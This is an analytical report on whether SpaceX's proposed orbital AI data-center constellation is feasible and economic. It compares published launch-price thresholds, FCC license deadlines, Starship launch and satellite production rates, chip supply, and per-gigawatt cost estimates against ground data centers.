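Critics and supporters cite many different launch prices at which orbital data centers would make sense. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each price has to cover.

| Threshold per kilogram | Source | What happens at that price | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 to $1,000, including the satellite's construction | Turyshev | Satellites cost no more than ground infrastructure, with chips left out of both | Published formula |
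| $250 | Forethought | Solar power in orbit matches off-grid solar with gas backup | Published model |
| $200 | Google | Launch costs are similar to a ground data center's energy bill | Published comparison |
| "Low hundreds" | Unnamed analysts quoted by Brock | Orbital data centers become commercially viable | None given |
| $100 | Forethought | The whole data center costs about the same in orbit | Published model |
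| $50 | Forethought | Orbital power is cheaper than any current source on the ground | Published model |
| $20 to $30 | Various critics | Unclear | None found |

Turyshev puts the cost of buildings, power and cooling on the ground at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. He divides this by 40 kilograms of satellite per kilowatt to get a limit of $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, which has to cover both building and launching the satellite. Falcon 9's list price for launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit. Each $1,000 per kilowatt that SpaceX spends on operations or links to the ground lowers the limit by $25 per kilogram.

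The limit depends heavily on mass per kilowatt. At 14 kilograms per kilowatt, the low estimate for AI1, it would be about $700 to $2,800 per kilogram. At Musk's figure of 10 kilograms, it would be $1,000 to $4,000, and the top of that range is more than Falcon 9 customers pay now. If satellites were that light, SpaceX might not need full reuse to compete with the most expensive ground sites.

Google's $200 per kilogram is the launch price its Project Suncatcher team expects by the mid-2030s. The team compared the cost of launching a kilowatt, spread over the satellite's life, with what data centers on the ground pay for energy. Van Berkel estimates that they pay about $600 per kilowatt a year. At $200 per kilogram, launch costs spread over five years would match that only if the satellite weighed no more than 15 kilograms per kilowatt. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, launch would cost $1,600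 a year for each kilowatt. Even a 15-kilogram-per-kilowatt satellite might cost more overall than a ground data center, because SpaceX would also have to build it.

Van Berkel also uses the $200 figure, but as the price he expects Starship to reach. He does not derive it. Forethought's formula suggests the goal is modest, since SpaceX could get below $200 by flying each booster ten times and each Ship just twice.

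Brock's article gives no calculation for its "low hundreds," although they agree with most of the published thresholds. Forethought's $100 is the most relevant figure because it comes from a comparison of complete data centers, including chips and failures. The comparison assumes that engineers can make the servers 17% lighter than those on the ground.

A limited search found no derivation for the launch price of $20 to $30 per kilogram that some critics say is needed. By Forethought's estimates, SpaceX would have to fly each stage 50 to 100 times to reach that price, and none of the published models requires one that low. Launch might still need to be that cheap if satellites are expensive to build. At the bottom of Turyshev's range, for example, a construction cost of $225 per kilogram would leave only $25 for launch. Starlink-type solar panels cost about $68 per kilogram by Forethought's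 figures, but the lasers, thrusters and computer housings would probably cost much more.

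## Could enough satellites be built and launched in time?

SpaceX is very unlikely to launch a million satellites on Musk's schedule, even if each one is affordable. Under its US license, granted in November 2026, it has until 2040. Finishing by then would still take thousands of Starship launches a year and about 80 times as many satellites a year as SpaceX launched for Starlink in 2025. A fleet of around 100,000 by the mid-2030s is more plausible, but SpaceX would need permission for more launches, and its factories would have to grow very fast.

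### What the FCC approved

The FCC approved the constellation, which SpaceX now calls Starmind, on 25 November. The order grants part of the application and defers the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). SpaceX may fly up to a million satellites in six layers between 500 and 1,002 km. It had asked for altitudes up to 2,000 km, so the license excludes the proposed orbits with the strongest radiation and the longest-lasting debris. The satellites may also use certain radio frequencies for tracking and emergency commands when their lasers fail.

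SpaceX cannot use most of those layers yet. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that the FCC accepted the company's debris plan only for the two layers below 600 km. The other four start at 686 km or higher, and SpaceX must submit a final debris plan and get its license modified before launching there. The FCC normally expects a satellite in this region to re-enter the atmosphere within five years of finishing its mission. SpaceX wants to move some of the higher satellites into disposal orbits around the Earth or into orbit around the Sun instead, and the FCC deferred its decision on whether to allow this.

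The missing approval matters because, as Canales (2026) points out in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, SpaceX's layout puts nearly all the satellites above 600 km. If each satellite in the full constellation lasted five years, about 550 would reach the end of their lives every day.

The FCC license removes a legal obstacle but is not evidence that SpaceX can build the system, because the FCC did not assess whether the plan would work. The agency told objectors that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*), and Canales reports that it also declined to judge the plan's commercial prospects.

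### The deadlines

Under new FCC rules, SpaceX doesn't have to post a bond, but it has to meet deadlines to keep the license. A satellite counts toward those deadlines only when it is operating in its assigned orbit.

The table shows how many satellites SpaceX would have to launch each year to meet the deadlines. It assumes that each satellite provides 120 kilowatts, like AI1, and lasts five years, so SpaceX must have launched every satellite working at a deadline within the previous five years. The launch figures assume that each Starship carries 150 tonnes.

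| Deadline (25 November) | Satellites working | Computing | Satellites launched per year | Starship launches per year at AI1's reported density (14 to 18 kg/kW) | Starship launches per year on Turyshev's budget (34 to 59 kg/kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | 120 kW | | | |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 12 GW | 20,000 | 230 to 290 | 540 to 940 |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 60 GW | 100,000 | 1,140 to 1,430 | 2,700 to 4,700 |
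| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 GW | 200,000 | 2,290 to 2,860 | 5,400 to 9,400 |

These are averages, and the actual launch rate would be less even. The number of working satellites has to rise by 500,000 in the two years between the last two deadlines, so SpaceX would have to launch at least 250,000 satellites a year, not counting replacements for old ones.

The FCC's schedule is much slower than Musk's public forecasts. His February prediction of a few hundred gigawatts a year would have to come true by early 2031, when the FCC will not yet require any satellites. In January 2036, a decade after SpaceX applied, it will require only a tenth of the total. SpaceX also wrote in its application that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI computing "within a few years", Scientific American reported. Like Musk's forecast of two to three years, that one is about cost and sets no date for finishing the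 constellation.

Late deadlines are weak evidence that SpaceX expects to be slow. As Smith explains, the FCC sets deadlines to keep companies from holding on to frequencies that others could use. Operators are free to move faster, and the AI1 prototype flights are planned for early 2027, more than six years before the first deadline.

### How many rockets would it take?

A million 120-kilowatt satellites would weigh 1.2 million tonnes at Musk's original 10 kilograms per kilowatt and take 8,000 full Starship launches. At the mass per kilowatt reported for AI1, they would take 11,000 to 14,000 launches. Under Turyshev's mass budget, they would weigh 4 to 7 million tonnes and take roughly 27,000 to 47,000 launches. SpaceX would have to repeat these launches every five years to replace the satellites.

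Brock reported a MoffettNathanson estimate that Musk's goal would take 3,000 Starship launches a year, or about eight a day. Brock did not give the calculation, but the estimate is close to the 2,290 to 2,860 launches needed to replace 200,000 AI1 satellites a year, a fifth of a million-satellite fleet. It is too low for Musk's other goal of launching a million tonnes of satellites every year, which would take about 6,700 flights.

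The satellites' volume could raise the number of flights further. SpaceX's November flight carried 26 Starlinks, while a rocket carrying 150 tonnes of AI1 satellites would have to fit 70 to 88 of them. SpaceX has not shown how small a 70-meter satellite can fold. If only 26 fit in each rocket, launching a million would take more than 38,000 flights, regardless of how little they weighed.

SpaceX's record with Falcon is the best evidence that it can increase its launch rate quickly. Falcon 9 launches rose from about 25 in 2020 to 165 in 2025, according to figures that Forethought mislabels as rockets produced. Each launch needed a new upper stage, so SpaceX had to build one about every two days in 2025. Starship flies far less often, with four flights between April and early December 2026.

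Building enough Starships may be easier than flying them often. If each could fly every six days, about 50 would be enough for 3,000 launches a year, but they would wear out quickly. SpaceX would have to build 120 Ships and 120 boosters a year if each vehicle lasted 25 flights, or 300 of each if they lasted ten. Forethought reports that SpaceX has discussed making about 365 Starships a year and is building two large factories, in Texas and Florida, which it hoped to complete by the end of 2026.

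A six-day turnaround would beat the Falcon booster record of nine days, and SpaceX has not yet reflown a Ship.

### Would regulators allow the launches?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US rocket launches, limits how many Starships can launch from each site. In May, Forethought put the total at 145 launches a year. Canales used to work for Viasat, whose petition against Starmind the FCC rejected, but calculated about the same figure in December by counting launches approved or cleared at three sites.

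If every flight carried 150 tonnes, 145 launches a year could carry 1.2 to 1.5 gigawatts of AI1 satellites, or about 0.5 gigawatts of satellites at the 40 kilograms per kilowatt typical of current technology. If the satellites last five years, total capacity would level off at 6 to 8 gigawatts with AI1 satellites and less than 3 gigawatts with current technology. Both are well short of the 12 gigawatts SpaceX needs in 2035.

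SpaceX would also need some of those launches for Starlink, its internet business. Smith puts the planned Starlink fleet at 42,000 satellites. If all were third-generation models of about two tonnes, replacing a fifth each year would take 112 full Starship launches, leaving 33 for AI satellites. SpaceX could keep launching some Starlinks on Falcon 9, but Starship's main advantage is that it can carry the larger models cheaply.

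The limit is a matter of policy, and the FAA could raise it. Forethought thinks it is more likely than not that the rules will not stop orbital data centers, partly because two 2025 presidential orders told agencies to speed up or drop environmental reviews of launches. It also warns that a very large increase could provoke opposition and a later administration might be less friendly to SpaceX.

The present launch limit is a bigger obstacle for a larger fleet. To have 100,000 AI1 satellites working in 2035 while maintaining Starlink, SpaceX would need approval for roughly 340 to 400 launches a year, two to three times the limit. Maintaining a million AI satellites would take at least 16 times the limit, not counting Starlink launches. Each of the three sites would then launch at least twice a day on average, with a booster returning each time and a Ship coming back from orbit. That schedule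 would leave little room for delays from bad weather, accidents or damaged towers.

### Could SpaceX build the satellites?

SpaceX launched about 2,500 Starlinks in 2025, or seven a day, according to Forethought. No other satellite program comes close, but at that rate a million would take 400 years. Meeting the 2035 deadline would require eight times the 2025 output for five years. Maintaining the full constellation would require 80 times the 2025 output, or one satellite every two and a half minutes around the clock.

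Forethought expects SpaceX to be able to adapt much of what it uses for Starlink, including clean rooms, test facilities and automated assembly, but notes that an AI satellite's cooling, power distribution and dense packing of chips are all new. It still doubts that manufacturing will be a bottleneck, since SpaceX has several years to prepare while Starship matures. That argument is reasonable for a first production line but weaker for an 80-fold increase, which Forethought does not examine.

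The supply of some parts would also have to grow by a larger factor than the number of satellites. An AI1 needs 680 to 1,200 square meters of solar panels, depending on the cells, compared with about 100 on a second-generation Starlink. Two hundred thousand AI1s a year would use 136 to 240 square kilometers of panels, at least 500 times the total on all the Starlinks launched in 2025.

The supply of solar cells is probably not the limit. Those panels would produce 41 to 47 gigawatts in orbit when new, and manufacturers already make several hundred gigawatts of ordinary silicon panels a year for use on the ground. SpaceX could buy or copy that technology if it accepts cells that wear out quickly. It would still have to mount the cells on light, folding arrays that survive a launch, and the industry that makes those arrays is tiny by comparison.

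### Where would the chips come from?

Chips are harder to obtain. If each satellite carries 72 GPUs, like the rack Musk compared it with, meeting the 2035 deadline would take about 1.4 million GPUs a year. Once the constellation is complete, replacing old satellites alone would take 14.4 million a year.

The IEA's forecast implies that the average electrical load of all the world's data centers will grow by about 11 gigawatts a year until 2030. Satellites for the 2035 deadline would add 2.4 gigawatts a year, a little over a fifth of that. Maintaining a million satellites would take 24 gigawatts of new chips a year, more than twice the forecast growth on the ground. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because chipmakers also supply replacements for old servers and their output will probably keep growing in the 2030s.

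Every GPU on a satellite is one that SpaceX or a competitor could have used on the ground, often months earlier. EconoTimes reported in November that Musk expected SpaceX to be able to add about 10 gigawatts of AI capacity on the ground in 2027. If he is right, the company would install nearly as much computing on land in one year as the FCC requires in orbit by late 2035, and for several years its satellites would compete with its own data centers for chips.

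This could change if SpaceX can make its own chips at its planned Terafab factory, or if power on the ground becomes so scarce that satellites could use finished chips that would otherwise sit in storage. Forethought thinks chip production may replace launch capacity as the main limit within three to five years, if Starship's development stays roughly on track.

### How fast could the fleet grow?

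Forethought describes a slow case and a fast case, which differ mainly in when SpaceX learns to reuse Starship quickly. It says it is especially uncertain about both because there are few precedents.

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Starship becomes rapidly reusable | mid-2030 | 2027 |
| Additional rocket factories | one | two, by the end of 2027 |
| Starships built | 18 by 2031 | at least 48 by early 2028 |
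| Time between flights of one Starship | six days | one day |
| Launches in a year | 1,095 | more than 10,000 |
| Computing in orbit | about 4 GW, launched during 2031 | up to 100 GW by the end of 2030 |

In the fast case, SpaceX would nearly fill its license ten years early. One condition of this case was met when Starship began releasing Starlinks in 2026. But SpaceX would now have to go from recovering its first Ship in November 2026 to flying Starships daily within about a year. Reaching 100 gigawatts would also take 833,000 satellites at 120 kilowatts each. Building them between 2028 and 2030 would mean making about 280,000 a year, more than 100 times Starlink's 2025 output, on a production line that does not yet exist. The fast case is not a realistic forecast, and it covers rockets in detail but says little about satellite production.

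Even the slow case is demanding. Each of the 18 Starships would fly 61 times in 2031, nearly twice the record for a Falcon booster over its whole life. The 1,095 launches are more than seven times the FAA's current limit, and SpaceX would have to launch 33,000 satellites that year to reach 4 gigawatts. But if it reached that rate and sustained it, it would have 20 gigawatts in orbit by the end of 2035, comfortably more than the FCC requires.

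Canales expects only a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet. Current launch limits and Starship's record support that view for the next few years, but it is too confident as a prediction for the 2030s, because the launch limits and SpaceX's production could both change. Forethought concludes that orbital data centers probably won't be a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030, but could account for much or even most of the new capacity over the following decade.

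Falcon launches grew by about 46% a year from 2020 to 2025. A rough estimate between these views applies that growth rate to AI satellites, starting with 2,500 launched in 2028, as many as all the Starlinks SpaceX launched in 2025. If each satellite lasted five years, about 95,000 would be working at the end of 2035, just short of the 100,000 required. The fleet would then fall behind, with about 290,000 at the end of 2038 and 625,000, or 75 gigawatts, at the end of 2040.

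Starting with 2,500 satellites in the first year is optimistic for a new design. If SpaceX reached that number in 2030 instead, it would have about 45,000 working satellites at the end of 2035, less than half of what the FCC requires. At the end of 2040 it would have about 290,000, which would provide about 35 gigawatts of computing, a little over a third of what Musk wants to launch in a single year.

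## Would the whole system cost less than one on the ground?

At today's prices, a gigawatt of AI computing in orbit would cost roughly two to three and a half times as much as one on the ground, including the chips. Orbit could match the ground if the launch price fell to around $100 per kilogram and SpaceX built its satellites for about a quarter to a half of what a Starlink costs per watt. SpaceX has not published how much the satellites would cost to build, which would be the most important unknown once Starship is cheap to fly.

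### What each side pays for

Tim Farrar told Brock that the question was whether orbital data centers made more economic sense than building on the ground, not whether they could work. Both need the same chips but differ in most other costs, so a fair comparison has to include the cost of the chips for both or for neither.

| Expense | On the ground | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Same cost | Same cost |
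| Power | Grid connection, electrical equipment, electricity bills | Solar panels |
| Cooling | Chillers, pumps and fans | Radiators |
| Housing | Land and buildings | Satellite structure, thrusters and shielding |
| Data | Fiber-optic cables | Lasers, antennas and ground stations |
| Delivery | Ordinary freight | Rocket launches |
| Upkeep | Staff, repairs and taxes | Replacement satellites, flight control and disposal |

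Van Berkel estimates that the chips for one gigawatt cost $12 billion to $20 billion, while Forethought estimates $25.6 billion. The calculations below use Forethought's figure.

By van Berkel's figures, a data center on the ground costs $26.5 billion to $41 billion per gigawatt to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, excluding chips and networking. If an operator charged all the construction to the first five years, the five-year cost would be $31 billion to $46 billion. But the buildings and electrical equipment can serve about four generations of chips. Spreading construction over 20 years lowers the five-year cost to between $11 billion and $15 billion. Forethought's figure for a grid-connected data center, $12 billion without chips, falls in that range. Choosing 20 years instead of five lowers the ground total by a factor of three, about as much as the gap between orbit and ground in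 the estimate that critics quoted most often in April.

### Why the published totals disagree

That estimate came from IEEE Spectrum. The Next Web reported it as "upwards of $50 billion" for one gigawatt in orbit, including five years of operation, or roughly three times the cost on the ground. The numbers match those from a public calculator by Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space startup Varda, and probably came from it. *Crunching the numbers* (2026), an article in The Economist, gives the calculator's totals as $51.1 billion in orbit and $15.9 billion on the ground. Neither total includes the GPUs. Adding $25.6 billion of chips to each would lower the ratio from roughly three to 1.8.

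McCalip's result depends heavily on the inputs. Fernholz reported that an earlier version put the orbital system's cost at $42.4 billion. The $51.1 billion version assumes a launch price of $500 per kilogram, a mass of 27 kilograms per kilowatt, and a building cost of $22 per watt, which is McCalip's estimate for current Starlinks. That launch price favors SpaceX, since it is a third of today's $1,500. At today's price, launching the same satellites would cost another $27 billion.

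The Economist also ran the calculator with figures from Starcloud's Philip Johnston, whose satellites would weigh 14 kilograms per kilowatt and cost less than $5 per watt to build. The orbital total fell to $16.7 billion, only 5% more than the total on the ground. The lighter satellites would save about $6 billion in launch costs, so most of the $34 billion drop comes from cheaper construction. The total fell to $12.1 billion with launches at $200 per kilogram, and to $11.1 billion with 5% of GPUs failing each year instead of 9%. These figures are a startup's targets. Johnston said that GPUs had worked better in space than expected but was reluctant to share the data.

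According to Deep News' *Not Science Fiction! By 2030, Space Data Center Costs to Match Ground-Based*, Deutsche Bank's January 2026 model puts a gigawatt, excluding chips, at $114 billion in orbit and $16 billion on the ground at 2026 costs. In an "optimized 2032 scenario", orbit falls to $18 billion and the ground stays at $16 billion. The model assumes that the launch price falls from $1,600 to $67 per kilogram, that a 150-kilowatt satellite costs less than $2 million, and that nobody finds a cheaper way to build on the ground. However, the bank expected orbit to come close to parity only "well into the 2030s", according to Isidore in *Elon Musk’s bold new plan to put AI in orbit*.

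Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) puts the cost before chips at $75 billion per gigawatt in orbit and $17 billion on the ground. It argues that the gap is closing because Nvidia's guidance for its next systems points toward $100 billion per gigawatt. That argument is weak because, if the increase comes from more expensive chips, an orbital operator has to pay it too. The ratio between the total costs would then shrink, but the difference in dollars would stay the same.

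The table puts these estimates on a common basis. The last column adds $25.6 billion of chips to both the orbital and ground costs. Forethought's rows use its grid-connected data center as the ground comparison.

| Estimate for 1 GW | Launch price per kg | Orbit, without chips | Ground, without chips | Orbit ÷ ground, without chips | Orbit ÷ ground, with chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank, 2026 | $1,600 | $114 billion | $16 billion | 7.1 | 3.4 |
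| Futurum Group | Not given | $75 billion | $17 billion | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| McCalip | $500 | $51.1 billion | $15.9 billion | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| McCalip, with Starcloud's figures | $500 | $16.7 billion | $15.9 billion | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Forethought, conservative | $250 | $22.6 billion | $12.0 billion | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Forethought, median | $100 | $9.4 billion | $12.0 billion | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Deutsche Bank, 2032 | $67 | $18 billion | $16 billion | 1.1 | 1.0 |
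| Forethought, bullish | $50 | $4.7 billion | $12.0 billion | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With chips included, Forethought's total for the orbital system is $48.2 billion in its conservative case, and $35.0 billion and $30.3 billion in the other two. Its ground totals range from $36.8 billion for a site with solar panels and gas to $42.5 billion for one with only solar panels and batteries. Even the conservative orbital case costs only 13% more than the most expensive ground case.

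Other estimates are harder to place in the table. The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie put the cost of a gigawatt in orbit at $170 billion, three times the cost on the ground, according to a Barron's report quoted in the forum thread *Data Centers In Space Space space*. Launch and satellites make up about $100 billion of that, so the rest probably includes the chips. The firm says orbit would be competitive if launch costs fell by 70%. But even if the whole $100 billion were for launch, a 70% cut would leave a total of $100 billion, well above the implied $57 billion on the ground. Something else, such as the cost of the satellites, would have to change too.

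BNP Paribas compared the cost of launching a gigawatt of computing at current prices, more than $100 billion, with the cost of an entire data center on the ground, about $50 billion, SatNews reports. The orbital figure leaves out the satellites and chips, so the gap at those prices would be even wider. The bank expects orbital data centers to become viable if launch prices fall below about $300 per kilogram.

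The consulting firm BCG is the most pessimistic about the long run. It estimates that computing in orbit now costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as on the ground, and expects the ratio to fall to about 1.5 over the next decade. It still expects satellites to win 10 to 15% of the AI data-center market by 2040, because some customers will pay extra for advantages such as processing data that must not cross national borders. What the 1.5 figure implies depends on whether BCG counts the chips. If it does, the rest of the system would cost about 2.6 times as much in orbit as in Forethought's grid-connected case. If it doesn't, the customer's whole bill would be only 16% higher.

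Google's researchers compare only the cost of power. TechTarget reports their June 2026 estimate that orbital power costs about $14,700 per kilowatt per year at today's launch price of about $3,600 per kilogram, compared with $570 to $3,000 for US data centers. If the launch price fell to $200 per kilogram, orbital power would cost around $810 per kilowatt per year. Both drops are 18-fold, so the estimate seems to cover only launch and leave out the cost of building the satellite.

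### Would the constellation cost trillions?

MoffettNathanson's estimate of "trillions" includes chips. Saifutdinova reports in *The need for capital will be huge* that the firm's analysts calculated that 100 gigawatts in orbit would cost $4 trillion to $5 trillion if SpaceX bought its hardware from Nvidia, and about $2 trillion less if it used its own chips. At Forethought's price, the chips alone would cost $2.6 trillion.

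The article presents the $5 trillion as a yearly cost, which is right only for Musk's goal of adding 100 gigawatts every year. Keeping a million satellites in orbit takes 20 gigawatts of replacements a year, which would cost $0.8 trillion to $1 trillion at the same rate.

By Forethought's figures, the 120 gigawatts that Ars Technica describes for the constellation would cost $3.6 trillion to $5.8 trillion in orbit and $4.4 trillion to $5.1 trillion on the ground. A total in the trillions therefore does not show that orbit is more expensive. An estimate of $1 trillion would have to leave out the chips, because it would allow only about $8 billion per gigawatt.

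A stronger objection is that SpaceX may be unable to pay for the system on its own. The company spent $20.7 billion on capital projects in 2025 and hoped to raise up to $75 billion in its share sale. Even at Forethought's median cost, $75 billion would pay for about two gigawatts. The 12 gigawatts that SpaceX needs in 2035 to meet its license deadline would cost $420 billion, so customers or lenders would have to supply most of the money.

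### How much can SpaceX spend on a satellite?

Turyshev reduces the comparison to one condition. Orbit can compete only if:

(L + B) × m + C_link + C_ops ≤ C_terr

- L is the launch price per kilogram.
- B is the cost of building the satellite, per kilogram. It includes materials, assembly, testing, rejected units and a share of development costs.
- m is the mass per kilowatt.
- C_link is the cost per kilowatt of exchanging data with the ground.
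- C_ops covers other costs over the satellite's life, such as insurance and disposal, per kilowatt.
- C_terr is the cost per kilowatt of buildings, power equipment and cooling on the ground. It excludes chips.

Turyshev puts the ground cost at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. If link and operations costs (C_link and C_ops) are set to zero, an orbital system weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt can cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch without exceeding the ground cost. At Musk's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, the limit is $1,000 to $4,000 per kilogram.

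The cost of transferring data depends on the kind of computing. In one of Turyshev's examples, each kilowatt-hour of computing requires exchanging 15 gigabytes with the ground. A kilowatt of computing that is busy 80% of the time would transfer about 105,000 gigabytes a year. At just under one cent per gigabyte, that costs $1,000 a year, which Turyshev treats as equivalent to $10,000 up front, the entire allowance at the low end of his range. Written answers need far less data. At 0.12 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, the rate for a satellite producing a million tokens per second, data transfer for the same kilowatt would cost about $8 a year.

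The basic condition compares only purchase prices, so it ignores two differences that partly cancel out. Satellites last about five years and ground buildings about 20, which favors the ground. Satellites also have no electricity bill, which favors orbit. Turyshev accounts for both with a separate formula that spreads all the costs over the energy the computers use. Under the same approach, with 8% interest and van Berkel's running costs, SpaceX could spend between $7,700 and $19,900 per kilowatt on a five-year satellite. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, that is $190 to $500 per kilogram, between half and about three quarters of what the basic condition allows. If 9% of the chips failed each year, the limit would fall to between $150 and $400 per kilogram.

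McCalip estimates that a Starlink satellite costs $22 per watt, or $22,000 per kilowatt. That is more than the highest of these limits, so a satellite with the same cost per watt could not compete even if SpaceX launched it for free.

In late November, *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026) described Turyshev's analysis as a new paper. The paper's figures for solar panels, radiators, mass and cost match those in the version dated 1 May, so it appears to be the same paper and adds no independent support. Tomaswick also misstates the main result, writing that launch alone costs three to thirteen times as much as launching and building a data center. Turyshev's ratio actually compares Falcon 9's list price with the most an operator could afford to spend.

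### Which assumption matters most?

A simplified calculation shows the effect of each assumption. It leaves out chips, interest and the cost of data links:

five-year cost = (mass × launch price + building cost) × failure penalty × 5 ÷ satellite life

Mass and building cost are per kilowatt, and the failure penalty is calculated by applying Turyshev's formula to chip losses. A critic might assume 40 kilograms per kilowatt, today's launch price of $1,500 per kilogram, Starlink's building cost, a five-year life and a 9% yearly chip loss. On those assumptions, launching a gigawatt would cost $60 billion and building the satellites would cost $22 billion. Multiplying by the failure penalty of 1.25 brings the total to $103 billion, compared with $12 billion to $16 billion on the ground.

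The table changes one assumption at a time. The right-hand column uses the same starting case, except that launches cost $100 per kilogram, roughly what Forethought expects once each Starship stage flies ten times.

| Change | Starting at $1,500/kg | Starting at $100/kg |
|---|---|---|
| None | $103 billion | $33 billion |
| Launch price falls to $100 (left) or $50 (right) | $33 billion | $30 billion |
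| Mass falls from 40 to 14 kg per kilowatt | $54 billion | $29 billion |
| Satellites last seven years instead of five | $80 billion | $25 billion |
| Building cost falls from $22 to $5 per watt | $82 billion | $11 billion |
| Yearly chip loss falls from 9% to 3% | $88 billion | $28 billion |

At today's prices, launch cost affects the total most, followed by mass. Cheaper launches would cut the total by more than two thirds, but no single change would make orbit competitive. Once launches cost $100 per kilogram, building the satellites becomes the largest cost, and lowering it is the only change in the table that brings orbit down to the cost of a system on the ground. If SpaceX achieved every other improvement in the right-hand column but still paid $22 per watt to build the satellites, the total would be $18 billion. If it also built them at the lower cost, the total would be less than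 $5 billion.

The changes partly depend on one another. A lighter solar array may cost more to build. A satellite that lasts seven years would run old chips for its last two years, and the calculation does not include the chips' falling value.

With launches at $100 per kilogram and 9% of chips failing each year, SpaceX would have to build a satellite with AI1's 120 kilowatts for $0.7 million to $1.1 million, excluding chips, if it weighed 40 kilograms per kilowatt. At 14 kilograms per kilowatt, the low estimate for AI1, SpaceX could spend $1.0 million to $1.4 million. At Starlink's cost per watt, the satellite would cost $2.6 million.

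### What only SpaceX knows

A limited search found no independent model that prices AI1 from its published design, and SpaceX has not disclosed its expected cost. Outside figures for the cost of building AI satellites vary widely. Deutsche Bank's 2032 scenario assumes about $10 per watt, and Starcloud is aiming for less than $5. Subtracting launch costs and the surcharge for dead chips from Forethought's totals leaves about $5 per watt in its conservative case and $3 in its median case. If satellites cost $22 per watt instead, Forethought's median total would rise from $35 billion to about $61 billion, far above all of its ground cases.

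SpaceX has good reasons to expect its AI satellites to cost less per watt than Starlinks. They don't need Starlink's expensive antennas, and McCalip estimates that Starlink's cost has already fallen from $32 per watt in the original version to $22. However, AI1 adds large liquid-filled radiators and dense computer housings, which SpaceX has never produced in large numbers. A drop from $22 to $5 would also be much larger than Starlink's drop so far.

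Outsiders also have to guess what SpaceX pays for its own launches. The Economist estimates about a quarter of the price to customers, which would be $850 per kilogram on a Falcon 9. At that figure, the critic's $103 billion would fall to $70 billion, still more than four times the cost on the ground. Outsiders don't know AI1's finished mass or the price of any chips that SpaceX makes itself, either. Even SpaceX cannot know how often chips will fail in orbit until it has run many satellites for several years.

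### What industry leaders say

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said on a podcast in February that the economics of orbital data centers were still unattractive. "We should definitely work on the ground first because we're already here," he said, according to Brock. Nvidia sells chips for both places, so Huang has less reason than most to favor one over the other. Nvidia has since redesigned a computing platform for space with SpaceX, but it can sell equipment for satellites without believing that they will be cheaper than data centers on the ground.

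Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the idea "ridiculous" and said "we are not there yet". OpenAI competes with SpaceX's AI business, so he has a reason to play down its plans. But Isidore reports that in summer 2025 Altman considered buying Stoke Space, a rocket company, to put data centers in orbit. He therefore seems to object to Musk's timing rather than to the idea itself.

Musk has the largest financial interest in the plan. In his original calculation, quoted by van Berkel, he promised computing with "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs". That leaves out replacing satellites, which is a form of maintenance, and steering them away from collisions. According to SpaceX's prospectus, the economics depend on a fully reusable Starship.

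SpaceX might also build the system before it is the cheapest option. Forethought thinks the company could reasonably accept losses at first, because it will probably be the only low-cost provider of heavy launches for several years and could secure the market before rivals catch up. Patrick Bowen, who runs the AI chip startup Neurophos, told TechTarget that SpaceX does not need to be cheaper than the ground and "just needs to be faster."

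If SpaceX could add computing capacity sooner in orbit than on the ground, the earlier revenue could justify a moderate premium. Forethought's conservative orbital case costs $10.6 billion more than its grid-connected data center. That is about five months of the $2.2 billion that Anthropic and Google pay SpaceX each month for GPUs at Colossus. In McCalip's baseline, the gap is $35 billion, or about 16 months of those payments. Much of the revenue pays for the chips, so SpaceX would have to avoid a delay longer than these periods to cover the extra cost.
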